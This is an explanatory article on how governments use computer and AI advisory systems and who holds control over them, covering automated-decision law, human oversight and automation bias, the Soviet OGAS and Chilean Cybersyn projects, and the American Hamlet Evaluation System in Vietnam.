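# Government use of AI advisers: control, dependence and failure

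## What government advisory systems are and who controls them

A government advisory system is a computer system that informs or recommends a decision that a minister, official or public body remains formally responsible for making. The older and broader name is decision-support system. Decision support grew out of research on how organisations make decisions, much of it at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and became a separate research field in the mid-1970s. Governments have used such systems since the 1960s. Some only display figures, such as this month's tax receipts beside last year's. Others forecast what a policy would cost, score benefit claims for the risk of fraud, or rank a minister's options. In the 2020s officials also began asking AI systems questions in ordinary language and receiving answers in prose.

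A minister can question a human adviser and can usually find another one. How far a minister can do the same with a computer system depends on who holds its data, who can alter the program and who can switch it off. Different bodies often hold these powers, which can pass to others when the supplier or the government changes.

### Advice and decision

In principle, a system that decides by itself produces a result that takes effect without anyone's approval, such as stopping a payment or issuing a permit, while a decision-support system produces something that a person then uses. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which helps federal departments work out when the country's rules on automated decisions bind them, distinguishes full automation, where the system makes the decision about a client on its own, from partial automation,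 where it contributes to the decision. A system can contribute by producing a score, a summary of the client's file, or a recommendation to approve or deny, or by serving as a chatbot that officers consult for a course of action. The rules apply to all of these uses, even when an officer makes the final decision.

They apply only to decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, not to policy advice. For systems that support policy decisions, the guide only recommends that departments consider complying voluntarily. An AI filter for job applications is therefore covered, but a model that helps a cabinet settle the national budget normally would not be.

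In practice, whether a system advises or decides depends on how people use its output. Suppose a caseworker has 200 recommendations to approve in a working day of seven and a half hours, which leaves two and a quarter minutes for each. If a file takes ten minutes to read, she will approve most of them unread, though she signs every decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three positions for the human: in the loop, approving each decision; on the loop, monitoring and stepping in on exceptions; and over the loop, setting objectives and reviewing results in aggregate. Approving each decision is the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and under a heavy caseload it becomes rubber-stamping.

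Another cause, besides workload, is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence should lead people to reject it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that a system can shape an official's judgment by shifting their attention and confidence, even while the official keeps full formal authority. A participant in *Fault Lines* (2026), an interview study of the British public sector, described a near miss of this sort. A social worker had used the AI assistant Copilot to summarise an assessment, and the summary was completely different from what it should have been. The participant thought the client might not have received the right care plan if the social worker had not read it. The account is second-hand and concerns one case, but the summary, though only advice, could easily have determined the client's care.

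Lawmakers have had to define when such advice becomes a decision. Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* reports that the rule took effect on 5 February 2026. The earlier law prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects, apart from narrow exceptions, while the new one is more permissive but requires safeguards. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in Britain, had already said in 2019 that reviewers must actively check the recommendation, must not apply it routinely, and need the "authority and competence" to go against it. A review after the decision does not count as meaningful involvement. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (ADM stands for automated decision-making) distinguishes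 involvement, which happens while someone is making the decision, from intervention, which the affected person can ask for afterwards.

The same software can therefore support a decision or make it, depending on how staff use it. The ICO's draft guidance *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of a hospital system that sorts arriving patients by urgency. The system makes the decision unless staff meaningfully weigh its prediction. The *Data Protection Act 2018* now contains the same test for law enforcement. Under the Act, the Secretary of State can change how the test applies, with Parliament's approval, by specifying cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

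In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the European Union's highest court, the CJEU, held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only sent information and that its business partners made the decisions. But according to the German court that referred the case, banks refused loans in almost all cases where the score was too low. The judges reasoned that, on any narrower reading, the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone, because the agency would not have made a decision it had to explain and the bank generally does not have the information. The case is about private credit, but a ministry that buys risk scores from a company is in the same position as the bank.

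Requiring human oversight may even do harm. Many policies permit government algorithms on condition that a person oversees them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) warns that if people cannot do this effectively, the algorithms escape scrutiny and their underlying faults remain. How often staff disagree with a system is one clue to whether oversight is working. If an office has accepted every recommendation for a year, the system may be excellent, or staff may have stopped reading the recommendations. Someone has to review a sample of the accepted recommendations to find out which, a remedy that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists.

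### The parts of a system

Every advisory system has five parts. The data describe the situation, such as claims, prices or rainfall. The model is the procedure that turns data into an output. The interface is how the official sees that output, and its design affects how much the official doubts it, since a single figure looks more certain than a range. Operators feed, maintain and repair the system. The authority is the person or body that acts on the output and answers for the result. Most systems also need a patron, the office-holder or unit whose support keeps the system funded and in use. The patron may also be the authority, but a finance minister can fund a tool that only district engineers consult.

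AI systems differ in how well people can understand them. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into five types. In hand-coded systems, people write the rules. Glass-box systems learn rules from data, and experts can inspect those rules. A standard example is logistic regression, which gives each factor a visible weight. Black-box systems, such as deep neural networks, learn rules that even experts cannot meaningfully inspect. General-purpose systems are black boxes that a developer trains on a broad task and users then adapt to many narrower ones. Agentic systems take actions over time, so they do more than advise.

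A rule that is easy to understand can still have unexpected effects. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that declines benefits to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment. It may discriminate against women on maternity leave, a problem that appears only when the rule is applied to the records.

### Language models

Language models are general-purpose AI systems, trained on large amounts of text, that produce text in answer to a request. In basic training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, in a stretch of text. After "the reservoir is forty per cent", for example, "full" is a likely next token. After each round of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its predictions, to make the correct token more probable. To write an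 answer, the finished model selects a likely token, adds it to the text, and repeats the step. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions, and the same model can then summarise a report, draft a letter or compare two policies. A government assistant is typically a language model inside other software that supplies it with documents.

An auditor cannot look up a rule about droughts or pensions in the model's parameters. An official can ask the model for its reasons, but the same process generates the reply, and Rystrøm and colleagues caution that such explanations can be persuasive without reflecting the actual basis of the output. They also note that an outside provider often trains the model, so the office using it cannot fully inspect or control the training.

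### Custody

"Who controls the system?" is too coarse a question to have one answer. Custody, as the word is used here, consists of five powers:

- to hold the data, and decide who else may have them;
- to run the system from day to day;
- to change it, by altering the model, its inputs or its settings;
- to inspect it, by examining the code, the records and the outputs;
- to end it.

A body may have a legal power that it cannot use in practice. For example, a contract can entitle a ministry to inspect a system's source code, but that right is of little use if nobody on the ministry's staff can read code.

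Four arrangements are common: a ministry's own unit, a body with statutory independence from ministers, a contractor that builds and runs a system for the ministry, and a model that a supplier runs on its own machines and officials use over the internet. The table gives the typical position for each, but statutes and contracts vary.

| Power | Ministry's own unit | Body independent by law | Contractor | Model reached over the internet |
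|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the data | Ministry | The body, often with data from ministries | Ministry and contractor | Ministry; supplier receives whatever officials send |
| Run | Ministry | The body | Contractor | Supplier |
| Change | Ministry | The body | Contractor, on the ministry's order | Supplier; ministry can reword its instructions |
| Inspect | Ministry | The body, and outsiders if it publishes the model | As the contract allows | Supplier; ministry can test outputs |
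| End | Ministry | Legislature | Ministry; contractor when the term expires | Either side |

An invented example shows how the five powers can pass from one holder to another. A ministry of agriculture has a drought-advice tool. Every Monday the tool takes in rainfall and reservoir levels for twelve districts and recommends one of four levels of water restriction for each. A district water officer signs the order. Three hydrologists in the ministry wrote the tool's rules. One rule recommends level two when reservoirs are below 40 per cent and less than half the usual rain has fallen in the last ninety days. The ministry has all five powers. If an officer wants to know why her district is at level two, she phones a hydrologist.

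Then two of the hydrologists retire, and the ministry instead buys a service from a company that sends the same readings to a language model. The model returns a recommended level and a paragraph explaining it.

The company takes over running the tool entirely. Control of the data is split, because the ministry still owns the rain gauges but the history of recommendations accumulates on the company's servers. After five years, the ministry may have no copy of that history unless the contract secures one. The company also gains most of the power to change the tool. Officials can reword the instructions, but the company can replace the underlying model, and the same readings may then produce level three where they used to produce level two, without any decision by the ministry. A contract can provide for version pinning, which keeps a fixed version in use until the customer chooses to change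 it, but only for as long as the supplier offers that version. The ministry can inspect the tool only by testing it from outside, feeding in the readings from past droughts and comparing the answers.

The company can now stop the service, and the ministry formally keeps its power to do so. But the old code no longer runs and the last hydrologist has moved to another department, so the ministry would have to go without drought advice for a while if it cancelled. The water officer still signs the order and answers to the farmers, but she can no longer find out why the level is what it is.

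### Three risks

Single-authority dependence means that one leader, office, supplier or foreign government can end or redirect a system alone. Loss of institutional control means that the institution responsible for a decision lacks the powers to correct the system behind it or to do without that system. Opacity means that those who rely on a system cannot find out why it gave a particular output. A system can have any one of these problems without the others, although people often treat them as a single worry about "control".

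Suppose the drought tool is run in-house, and the deputy minister who backs it can close it with a memo. The ministry has every power over the tool and the rules are readable, so there is neither loss of control nor opacity, but the tool will last only as long as the deputy minister supports it.

Now suppose that four regional governments and the ministry own the tool jointly, that all five must agree to change it or shut it down, and that the law requires the ministry to use it. The rules are public. The ministry discovers that the tool overstates the water left because silt has reduced the reservoirs' capacity, but it cannot correct the error without the consent of all four regional governments.

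An advisory system can be opaque and still be under the ministry's control. Suppose the ministry trains a neural network on its own computers, under a statute that lets it retrain the network or shut it down only if a board votes to do so. The ministry can change the system with the board's approval, but nobody can explain why district nine is at level three. This combination is realistic because organisations have typically trained black-box models themselves, as Rystrøm and colleagues observe, and so have controlled data collection and development.

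Systems can be opaque for several reasons, which require different remedies. One reason is secrecy. SCHUFA gave the applicant her score and a broad outline of the method but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. A court order or a better contract can overcome such a refusal. Another reason is size, since a system can have thousands of interacting hand-written rules, more than anyone can keep in mind. With a neural network, even full disclosure may give the reader only numbers they can't interpret.

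The drought service that the ministry bought carries all three risks. The ministry could depend less on the company by switching to an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published, and running it on its own machines. The ministry would then decide when to change versions and when to stop using the model. But the water officer would still have no way to learn why her district is at level three.

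## Planning networks in the Soviet Union and Chile, 1959–1973

The Soviet Union and Chile, where officials rather than prices determined much of what factories produced, made two of the earliest attempts to give a whole government a computer adviser. Computers were scarce in both countries, but the attempts failed because of politics. Soviet scientists proposed a national planning network in 1959 and a more ambitious one in 1962, but never got the money to build either. Chile had part of a network running within a year of starting work, but lost it in the military coup of September 1973.

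### The Soviet proposals

The idea came out of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener launched in the late 1940s. Its central concept is feedback. A thermostat measures the temperature and corrects the heating, and a planner might measure output and correct the plan in the same way. The Soviet press at first treated the subject as American quackery. Benjamin Peters's *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (2012) quotes a 1954 philosophical dictionary that called it a "reactionary pseudoscience". Within a few years of Stalin's death in 1953, scientists and party officials had changed their minds. Peters explains that cybernetics appealed because it seemed to offer the state full control of information without the violence of Stalin's methods.

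Anatoly Kitov, an artillery officer, read Wiener's book in a secret military library in 1951, during the campaign against it. From 1954 he ran the Defence Ministry's Computing Centre No. 1, the first in the country. In a biographical article, Kitov and Kitova, his son and the daughter of his colleague Viktor Glushkov, date his first outline of a unified state network of computing centres to a 1958 brochure. In 1959 he put a plan to the Soviet leadership. According to Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*, the army would have an underground network of computer centres for war. In peacetime the centres would have little military data to process, so civilian planners could use them for economic problems. The army did not want civilian work on its machines. The plan was not carried out, and Kitov lost his post at the computing centre.

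Glushkov, a mathematician who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, took up the idea in 1962. His project became known as OGAS, from the Russian for an all-state automated system. The design had three tiers: a main computer centre in Moscow, up to 200 centres in other large cities, and up to 20,000 terminals at factories and other important sites, connected over existing telephone lines. New East Digital Archive describes it as a network laid over the Soviet economy's existing pyramid. But the design also let any terminal communicate with any other, which the existing hierarchy did not allow. Glushkov hoped the network would eventually handle payments too, moving the country towards a cashless economy.

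If a tractor works received a fifth less steel than planned, its paper report would go through the ministry to Moscow, and an answer might take weeks. With a network of this kind, the works could report the shortage the same day, the regional centre could look for spare steel nearby, and Moscow would need to recalculate the plan only if the region had none. According to *The Soviet InterNyet*, published by the Center for International Relations and Sustainable Development, computer models were meant to speed up state planning rather than replace it with market prices. Glushkov justified the expense mainly by the growth in bureaucracy it would avoid. He estimated in 1962 that if planners kept using paper, the planning bureaucracy would have to grow almost fortyfold by 1980.

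### The refusal of 1970

The project came under the Central Statistical Administration, the agency that gathered the country's economic figures. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed this arrangement, which he saw as a threat to his ministry. Ministries bargained over budgets and targets, and each knew more about its own factories than anyone else did. An agency with a terminal in every large plant could have checked their claims, and a network that also handled payments would have given the agency a role in the Finance Ministry's own work.

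On 1 October 1970 Glushkov went to the Kremlin to ask the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, to fund the full system. He expected the savings to repay the investment fivefold within fifteen years, and he warned that if the leadership delayed, economic difficulties would force it to reconsider in the second half of the decade. He was counting on the support of Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, and Alexei Kosygin, the prime minister, but both were absent. Garbuzov opposed him, and the Politburo refused the money. The party congress of 1971 had been due to authorise OGAS, but it endorsed only an expansion of local information systems. Glushkov later pursued another national network, which was also short of funds and never appeared.

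Individual ministries, meanwhile, built their own systems. Kitov and Glushkov, who had failed to connect the ministries, worked together on a system for the Ministry of Radio Industry, with Glushkov as scientific leader and Kitov as chief designer. Kitov and Kitova report that it became the model for nine defence ministries. A system confined to one ministry gave its minister better figures, but nobody outside the ministry could see them.

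Historians disagree somewhat about what this shows. Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation*, blames competition among self-interested institutions. He contrasts the Soviet case with ARPANET, the American forerunner of the internet, which grew out of well-managed state subsidies and collaboration among researchers. Gerovitch (2008), in *InterNyet*, traces how officials circulated, debated and revised the proposals, and puts more weight on the reformers' own position. He writes, as quoted in *A lost cyber utopia* (2020), that they hoped to reform the government with "a technological tool whose uses the government itself defined". The leadership also came to fear that automatic planning would weaken the party's hold on the economy, while some liberals disliked OGAS because they thought it would centralise too much.

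The ministries' own systems are good evidence for Peters's view. Officials who simply distrusted computers would not have bought them for their own departments. But Gerovitch's point explains why nobody could overrule the ministries on the reformers' behalf. Glushkov had no base of support outside the institutions he wanted to change. Even without the refusal, OGAS might not have worked. Connecting 20,000 sites by telephone would have been hard, and factory managers who sent false figures on paper could have done the same by terminal.

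### Chile's commission

Chile's project began in an emergency. Salvador Allende, a socialist elected president in 1970, was legally nationalizing industry faster than his government could manage it. By the end of 1971, the state had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other companies. In *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation*, the historian of technology Eden Medina (2006) reconstructs what followed from the project's papers and interviews with its builders. Workers often seized factories on their own initiative, and fewer than a quarter of the firms expropriated in the first year had been on the government's list. The state replaced their managers with appointees called interventors. The coalition parties divided these posts equally, whether or not they had competent people to fill them, and some workers would not take orders from a manager of another party.

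Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer, held the third-highest post in CORFO, the state development agency that ran the nationalised firms. In July 1971 he wrote to Stafford Beer, a British consultant whose books applied cybernetics to management, and asked for advice. Beer came to Santiago that November at $500 a day. Flores faced no opponent like Garbuzov. He told Medina that CORFO was so large that the project's cost was trivial compared with its budget, and that he "didn't need to convince people". Flores recruited his first team largely from his friends.

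Beer also needed the president's approval, and explained the plan to Allende in person on 12 November. Allende, who had trained as a pathologist, followed the biological comparisons easily. He asked for a system that was decentralising, anti-bureaucratic and open to workers' participation. When Beer reached the top of the diagram, which he had reserved for the president, Allende said, "At last, *el pueblo*" (the people). The project later took the name Cybersyn, from cybernetics and synergy.

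### The viable system model

Beer based his plan on his "viable system model", which describes how any organisation must arrange itself to survive in a changing environment. He derived it from the human nervous system, in which the spinal cord and lower brain regulate breathing and balance while the conscious mind attends to other things. The model has five numbered levels, which Beer called systems. In a state-owned textile enterprise, they would work as follows.

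- System 1 is the individual mills, which run themselves within set limits and produce figures on materials, output or attendance.
- System 2 is the channel that carries these figures between the mills and up to management.
- System 3 is the director of operations, who keeps the mills working normally together.
- System 4 plans and looks ahead. Most Chilean state enterprises had nobody doing this, so it would have meant a new layer of management.
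- System 5 is the chief executive, in Chile the interventor, who sets the overall direction.

This is based on the law of requisite variety, a principle from another British cybernetician, Ross Ashby. Variety here means the number of different states a system can be in. A controller needs at least as much variety in its responses as there is in the thing it controls. A minister cannot match the variety of several hundred factories, since on any day each may have trouble with its boilers, its cotton or its staff. The factories must therefore handle most problems themselves and pass up only those they cannot solve. Under the model, the top two levels intervene in daily production only when system 3 has failed to fix a serious problem within a set time.

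Beer also held that the pattern repeats. Each mill is a viable system with its own five levels, the enterprise is part of a larger system, its industrial sector, and the sector is part of CORFO. In theory, the same design could serve both the factory bench and the presidential palace. In practice, the prototype operated only at CORFO's level, and the plans for similar arrangements inside enterprises and plants were never realized.

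### Telex and the three ratios

The national computing agency, ECOM, could spare only one of its four mainframes because all were in heavy demand. This ruled out a network of computers, so Beer designed a network of telex machines, typewriters that send text to each other over a line, around a single computer. Medina reports in *Project Cybersyn*, an extract from her later book on the subject, that the state telecommunications company had 400 telex machines in storage, which the previous government had bought but never installed. This was lucky, because Chile was short of foreign currency and the United States was quietly cutting off its credit.

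The telex network, called Cybernet, was meant to reach every nationalised firm. Team members sometimes won over reluctant managers by promising them a free telex machine. Each firm could send figures only once a day, although Beer wrote of control in real time, and the staff in Santiago had to keep reminding managers to send them.

What the firms sent depended on engineers who visited each plant, drew a chart of how materials moved through it, and chose about five quantities to watch. One was the share of employees absent, which the team took as a sign of social unrest. Raw figures of this kind are hard to compare, since one plant counts metres of cloth and another tonnes of cement. Beer's answer, which he set out in *Brain of the Firm* (1972), was to reduce each to three ratios. They require three numbers:

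- actuality, what the plant is producing now;
- capability, what it could produce now with the same resources and constraints, if everyone worked well;
- potentiality, what it could produce if the government invested in it and removed the constraints.

Productivity is actuality divided by capability, latency is capability divided by potentiality, and performance is actuality divided by potentiality. For example, a mill might make 60 rolls of cloth a day (actuality), be able to make 80 with its present looms (capability), and be able to make 100 with a new boiler and reliable power (potentiality). Its productivity would be 60/80, or 0.75, and its latency 80/100, or 0.80. Its performance would be 60/100, or 0.60, which equals productivity times latency.

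The ratios have no units, so an official could compare a cloth mill with a cement works. An official could also use them to see who should fix a problem. The people running this mill are responsible for its low productivity, because they are losing 20 rolls a day that their looms could make. Improving the latency is up to whoever decides on investment, because the staff cannot supply the boiler themselves. If output falls to 48, productivity drops to 0.60 and performance to 0.48, while latency stays at 0.80, which shows that the problem is in how the mill is run and not in its equipment. The ratios depend on honest estimates of capability and potentiality, which are matters of judgement. A manager could hide the lost output by persuading the engineer that his looms can make only 65 rolls, which would raise the mill's measured productivity to 0.92.

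### From a bad day to an alert

The programs that checked the figures were called Cyberstride. The London office of the consulting firm Arthur Andersen wrote a temporary version, while Chilean engineers under Isaquino Benadof of ECOM worked on a permanent one. Cyberstride discarded readings within the normal range. According to Medina, when a reading fell outside that range, it used Bayesian forecasting to estimate what kind of change had begun. This method assigns probabilities to several explanations and updates them as data arrive. The possible explanations were a temporary anomaly, a step to a new level, and a linear or exponential trend.

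A simplified example with invented numbers and only two possible explanations shows the principle. The mill's productivity is normally 0.75, and ordinary daily variation has a standard deviation of 0.05. On Monday it is 0.60. Either something went wrong for one day, or the mill has dropped to a new level of 0.60. Monday's reading fits both explanations equally well, so the program can rely only on experience, which suggests that four in five such dips pass by themselves. The probability of a lasting drop is therefore 20 per cent, which is too low to justify alerting anyone yet.

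Tuesday's reading helps distinguish the two explanations. Suppose it is 0.74. That is almost exactly what one would expect if Monday's reading was a one-day fault, but it is 2.8 standard deviations too high if the mill had dropped to 0.60. With normally distributed variation, the reading is about 49 times as likely under the first explanation. The probability of a lasting drop falls to about half of one per cent, so the program can disregard Monday's reading.

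Suppose instead that Tuesday's figure is 0.63. It lies 2.4 standard deviations below the old level and only 0.6 above the new one, so it is about 15 times as likely if the drop is lasting as if it is not. The starting odds were four to one against a lasting drop, so the probability of one rises to 79 per cent. A reading of 0.61 on Wednesday takes it above 99 per cent. Judging the drop on three days of figures instead of one means that the official sees a warning only when there is probably something to fix.

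Beer called the warning an algedonic signal, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. In his design, it went at first only to the firm's interventor, who had a fixed time to deal with the problem in his own way. If the indicator had not recovered by then, the signal went to the committee for that industrial sector, later to CORFO's general management, and in the hardest cases to its most senior officials. Engineers set the recovery time for each firm, a task that Beer called "designing freedom" because a longer period gave the firm more independence from central control.

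The first printout came on 21 March 1972, and Beer telexed his colleague in London that they had done the impossible. But the daily routine Benadof described to Medina differed from the design. He said that figures arrived each afternoon, his office ran them through the computer, and the results went to CORFO's telex room without separate notice to the interventors. The scheme's claim to protect freedom depended most on the rule that a firm should hear of its trouble first, and that rule seems not to have been followed.

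### The simulator and the operations room

The other two parts made less progress. The economic simulator, CHECO (for Chilean economy), was meant to let officials test a policy on a model before adopting it. Ron Anderton, an engineer in England, wrote most of it with DYNAMO, a simulation program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a Chilean team checked his work. When they tested the model on national statistics, the results were poor. The team blamed the statistics, which came from different periods and arrived late. They may have been right, but people usually blame the data when a model does not fit. CHECO never left the experimental stage, so nobody found out whether the statistics were the cause.

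The operations room is the part people remember, because of the photographs. Seven swivel chairs faced inwards in a ring, with screens on the surrounding walls. The armrests had large buttons instead of keyboards, because Beer assumed that the men in the chairs could not type, and he wanted to remove "the girl between themselves and the machinery". He also argued that workers' committees could use such a room as easily as officials. The team planned cheap copies for factories, with blackboards instead of screens. A prototype was in place in Santiago by the end of December 1972, but its functions were very limited, and the screens showed slides that staff had prepared beforehand. Medina concludes that the room never became operational.

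### The strike of October 1972

In October 1972 an association of some 40,000 truck owners stopped work to protest against a plan for a state trucking company. Shopkeepers, bank clerks and professional bodies joined them, hoping to halt the economy and bring down the government. Flores set up an emergency centre at CORFO with members of the Cybersyn team, and the government extended the telex network beyond industry. The network carried about 2,000 messages a day, covering which roads were open, where fuel and raw materials were short, and which trucks were free. Gustavo Silva, who was responsible for energy at CORFO, said the network let the government coordinate the 200 or so trucks it could still use.

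The government survived, though Allende had to take three senior officers into his cabinet to end the strike. He made Flores economy minister soon afterwards. It is uncertain how much the telexes contributed to the government's survival, because the evidence comes mainly from people who ran the network or worked beside them, and nobody can say how the strike would have gone with telephones alone. Cybersyn clearly helped through its telex network, on which people typed questions and other people answered them. The statistical filter and the simulator played no role. In the terms of the previous section, the network gave officials information and left all the judging to them.

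After the strike, CORFO used the network to compile a daily report on production, transport and shortages, which a messenger carried to the presidential palace. The figures were several days old, but officials had previously waited six months for statistics. The telexes were back in use when the truckers struck again in August 1973, but knowing where the trucks were did not protect them from the government's opponents, who also attacked buses and trains. By the middle of the month, twenty people had died.

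### How much of it worked

Allende told Congress in May 1973 that the system included 26.7 per cent of the nationalised firms (more than a hundred), which earned half of the sector's revenue. Medina repeats the figure but says these firms belonged to the system "to some degree". By another count, engineers had fully modelled only about twenty factories and connected them to the computer. Both counts could be right if Allende's included every firm that had a telex and sent in some data. Modelling a factory was slow because one engineer had to do it alone.

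The government regularly used only one of the four parts, Cybernet. Cyberstride ran, but with incomplete models and without the alert procedure that justified it. The simulator was still an experiment, and the operations room was used as a showpiece. Medina (2011), in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, describes a system that Chile never fully implemented.

Even a finished Cybersyn would have measured the wrong things for much of 1973. It tracked materials and goods, while the country's troubles were inflation, hoarding, a shortage of foreign credit and political violence. Flores came to this view after the strike, and his close relationship with Beer fell apart as he turned to other work. Beer instead enlarged his plans to cover distribution, consumption and eventually the whole process of government. His plans included meters in people's homes for showing pleasure or displeasure at political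 speeches on television. His colleagues admired him, but some told him that his ideas were politically unrealistic.

### Central control or factory freedom

The Chilean public learned of the project in January 1973, and the reception was hostile. The magazine *Ercilla* alluded to Orwell's Big Brother, and the more right-wing *Qué Pasa* announced that the government was controlling people by computer. Two British magazines, *New Scientist* and *Science for People*, also accused the system of being overly centralised. Herb Grosch, a well-known American computer expert, called the concept "beastly", though he refused to believe that Beer's team could have built it so quickly with the equipment it had. Allende had given the critics some support by saying that his government favoured a centralised economy and that companies would have to conform to its plans.

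Beer replied that the design prevented what they feared, because the filter discarded ordinary figures before they reached senior officials. A firm in trouble had time to recover before anyone above it heard, and the government could focus on the few cases that needed its attention. Raúl Espejo, the project's director, later argued similarly that such technology could always be used coercively, but that this would have been a different project.

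Cybersyn was a weak instrument of surveillance, since it collected only about five indicators per plant, once a day. Under the intended rules, an interventor would have had more freedom than a manager who had to send everything to a ministry. But that freedom depended on settings that other people controlled. Engineers from CORFO and a state research institute decided which quantities counted, what range was normal and how long a firm had to fix a problem. Someone in Santiago could cut the recovery time from ten days to ten minutes by changing a number. The filter also kept no information from the centre, because the central computer received all the figures before discarding any. A factory had at most a share in one of the five powers of custody, through the part its workers were supposed to play in drawing up the model.

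Cybersyn's engineers had instructions to work with the workers' committees, but Medina found that they often condescended to workers or dealt only with managers, and most workers never heard of the project. Tomás Kohn, who modelled textile plants, wrote to Beer in April 1973 that he had not met one manager who was truly moved by the central idea. He said people accepted the work as long as it provided tools for "a more effective traditional management".

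The factories' one protection, which nobody had designed, was that they could stop cooperating. The system depended on people remembering to send a telex every afternoon, so it could not have forced much on anybody. At MADEMSA, a maker of electrical appliances, the interventor Raimundo Beca supported the project, and employees used its production figures as a basis for bonuses. Work on the project ended there when he left.

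Beer recognised the weakness in his own argument, warning in April 1973 that if officials took the tools without the rest of his design, the tools "could become instruments of oppression". By then the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa had invited him to build similar systems, presumably without the workers' committees. The critics were therefore right that the design allowed oppressive use, although Beer did not intend it. The system did too little in practice to show how it would have been used.

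### After the coup

On 8 September 1973 Allende asked the team to move the operations room into the presidential palace. Three days later the armed forces attacked the palace, and he was dead by two in the afternoon. Team members carried project documents out of CORFO's headquarters to keep them from being lost.

The military found the network intact and called in Espejo and others to explain it. After several attempts to understand the theory and the equipment, the officers gave up and dismantled the operations room. They abandoned the rest of the project too, including Cyberstride, whose programs had nothing to process without daily returns from the factories. Flores spent three years in prison before going into exile in the United States. Most of his former colleagues whom Medina interviewed three decades later held senior posts in universities or technology companies. They said the project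 had changed their lives, but few other Chileans remembered it.

OGAS and Cybersyn ended for nearly opposite reasons. Glushkov needed several powerful institutions to agree, and one that stood to lose from the plan was able to block it. Flores controlled the money and had the president's approval, so he needed almost nobody else's agreement. This is largely why Chile had a working printout four months after Beer arrived, while the Soviet Union had none after eight years of discussion. The same arrangement left Cybersyn without supporters elsewhere. No law required it, no opposition party had a stake in it, and hardly anyone outside the team understood it well enough to argue for keeping it.

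Broader support might not have saved Cybersyn. The new rulers killed or jailed many of their opponents and later sold off state firms, so Cybersyn lost both the government that had backed it and the job it was built to do. Some government economic models have survived changes of government, but in countries where elections decided who governed and the next finance minister still needed a forecast. The Soviet ministries' separate systems also remained useful, and the officials who had refused to share a network had good reason to maintain their own.

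## Models that leaders could not check, 1967–1991

OGAS and Cybersyn did not last long enough to show how leaders use computer results that arrive every month. Three other Cold War systems did supply results to people in power: American ratings of hamlets in Vietnam, population projections in China, and a Soviet index of relative strength. The leaders could not easily check these results, and people with a stake in them could influence the input data. This seems to have distorted the results far more in Moscow than in Saigon.

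### The Hamlet Evaluation System

The war in Vietnam had no front line to show who was winning. The United States and the South Vietnamese government were trying to take control of the countryside from the communist Viet Cong, a campaign they called pacification. In January 1967, at the request of the US Secretary of Defense, American officials in Saigon began to measure its progress with the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES). Each month the senior American adviser in every district graded each of its hamlets, the small settlements that make up a village. *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) tested the ratings for the US Army during the system's first year.

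The worksheet covered 35 topics, from Viet Cong attacks to drinking water, and the adviser graded many of them from A (best) to E. For schools, a hamlet earned a C if the government ran a primary school but at least a quarter of the children were not enrolled. It earned a B if at least 90 per cent were enrolled, so a hamlet with 80 per cent enrolled fitted neither description.

Advisers preferred to visit the hamlets they graded, but some had more than eighty, and some hamlets were dangerous to visit. Of the eleven advisers who thought their district's security poor, seven visited fewer than 60 per cent of their hamlets. Three-quarters of advisers named the district chief, the South Vietnamese official they worked beside, as a source, so the man who ran a district often helped to grade it. Advisers had their own reason to report progress, because the officer who reviewed their ratings at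 province headquarters also judged their performance.

Pool and colleagues gave each hamlet a single grade by converting its letter grades to numbers, from 5 for an A to 1 for an E, and averaging them. A hamlet with three Bs for security and two Ds for its school and clinic averages 3.2, which is a C, although none of its individual grades is a C. Computers in Saigon compiled the reports. The best-known result was the share of the rural population living in "relatively secure" places, which American officials put at 93 per cent in 1970. If C is the lowest grade that counts as secure, an adviser who raises a hamlet of 3,000 people from D to C adds all 3,000 to the secure population, even if only their clinic has improved.

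The staff closest to the hamlets, at the regional commands, provinces and districts, did not use the results to manage their work. Some told the researchers that this kind of war did not suit "computerization", and some district advisers said they never got back a condensed version of the data they had sent in. Few local decisions can therefore have depended on the grades. Their main use was to show people further away how the campaign was going.

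Starting in August 1967, Pool and colleagues visited 40 districts to test whether the ratings were reliable. In 28 of them, students from Saigon University interviewed 543 villagers and 66 hamlet officials, and the researchers used the interviews to grade 106 hamlets themselves. They then calculated the correlation between their grades and the advisers' grades. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement on which hamlets are better, and 0 means no relationship.

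| Advisers' ratings compared with | Overall | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers' answers | 0.07 | not measured | not measured |
| Hamlet chiefs' answers | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Researchers' judgement | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

Pool and colleagues concluded that the system was "basically sound" for the country and for whole districts, but not for single topics in single hamlets. In 20 of the 28 districts, the adviser's average was within one letter grade of the villagers' average, which is a weak test when most hamlets are graded B or C. Advisers came within one grade of the villagers in 68.9 per cent of hamlets, but the researchers calculated that chance alone would have produced 66.8 per cent. The interviewers could not enter the worst hamlets, so nobody checked the places where a wrong grade could do most harm. Excluding these hamlets may also have made the advisers look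 less accurate than they were, because leaving out extreme cases usually lowers a correlation.

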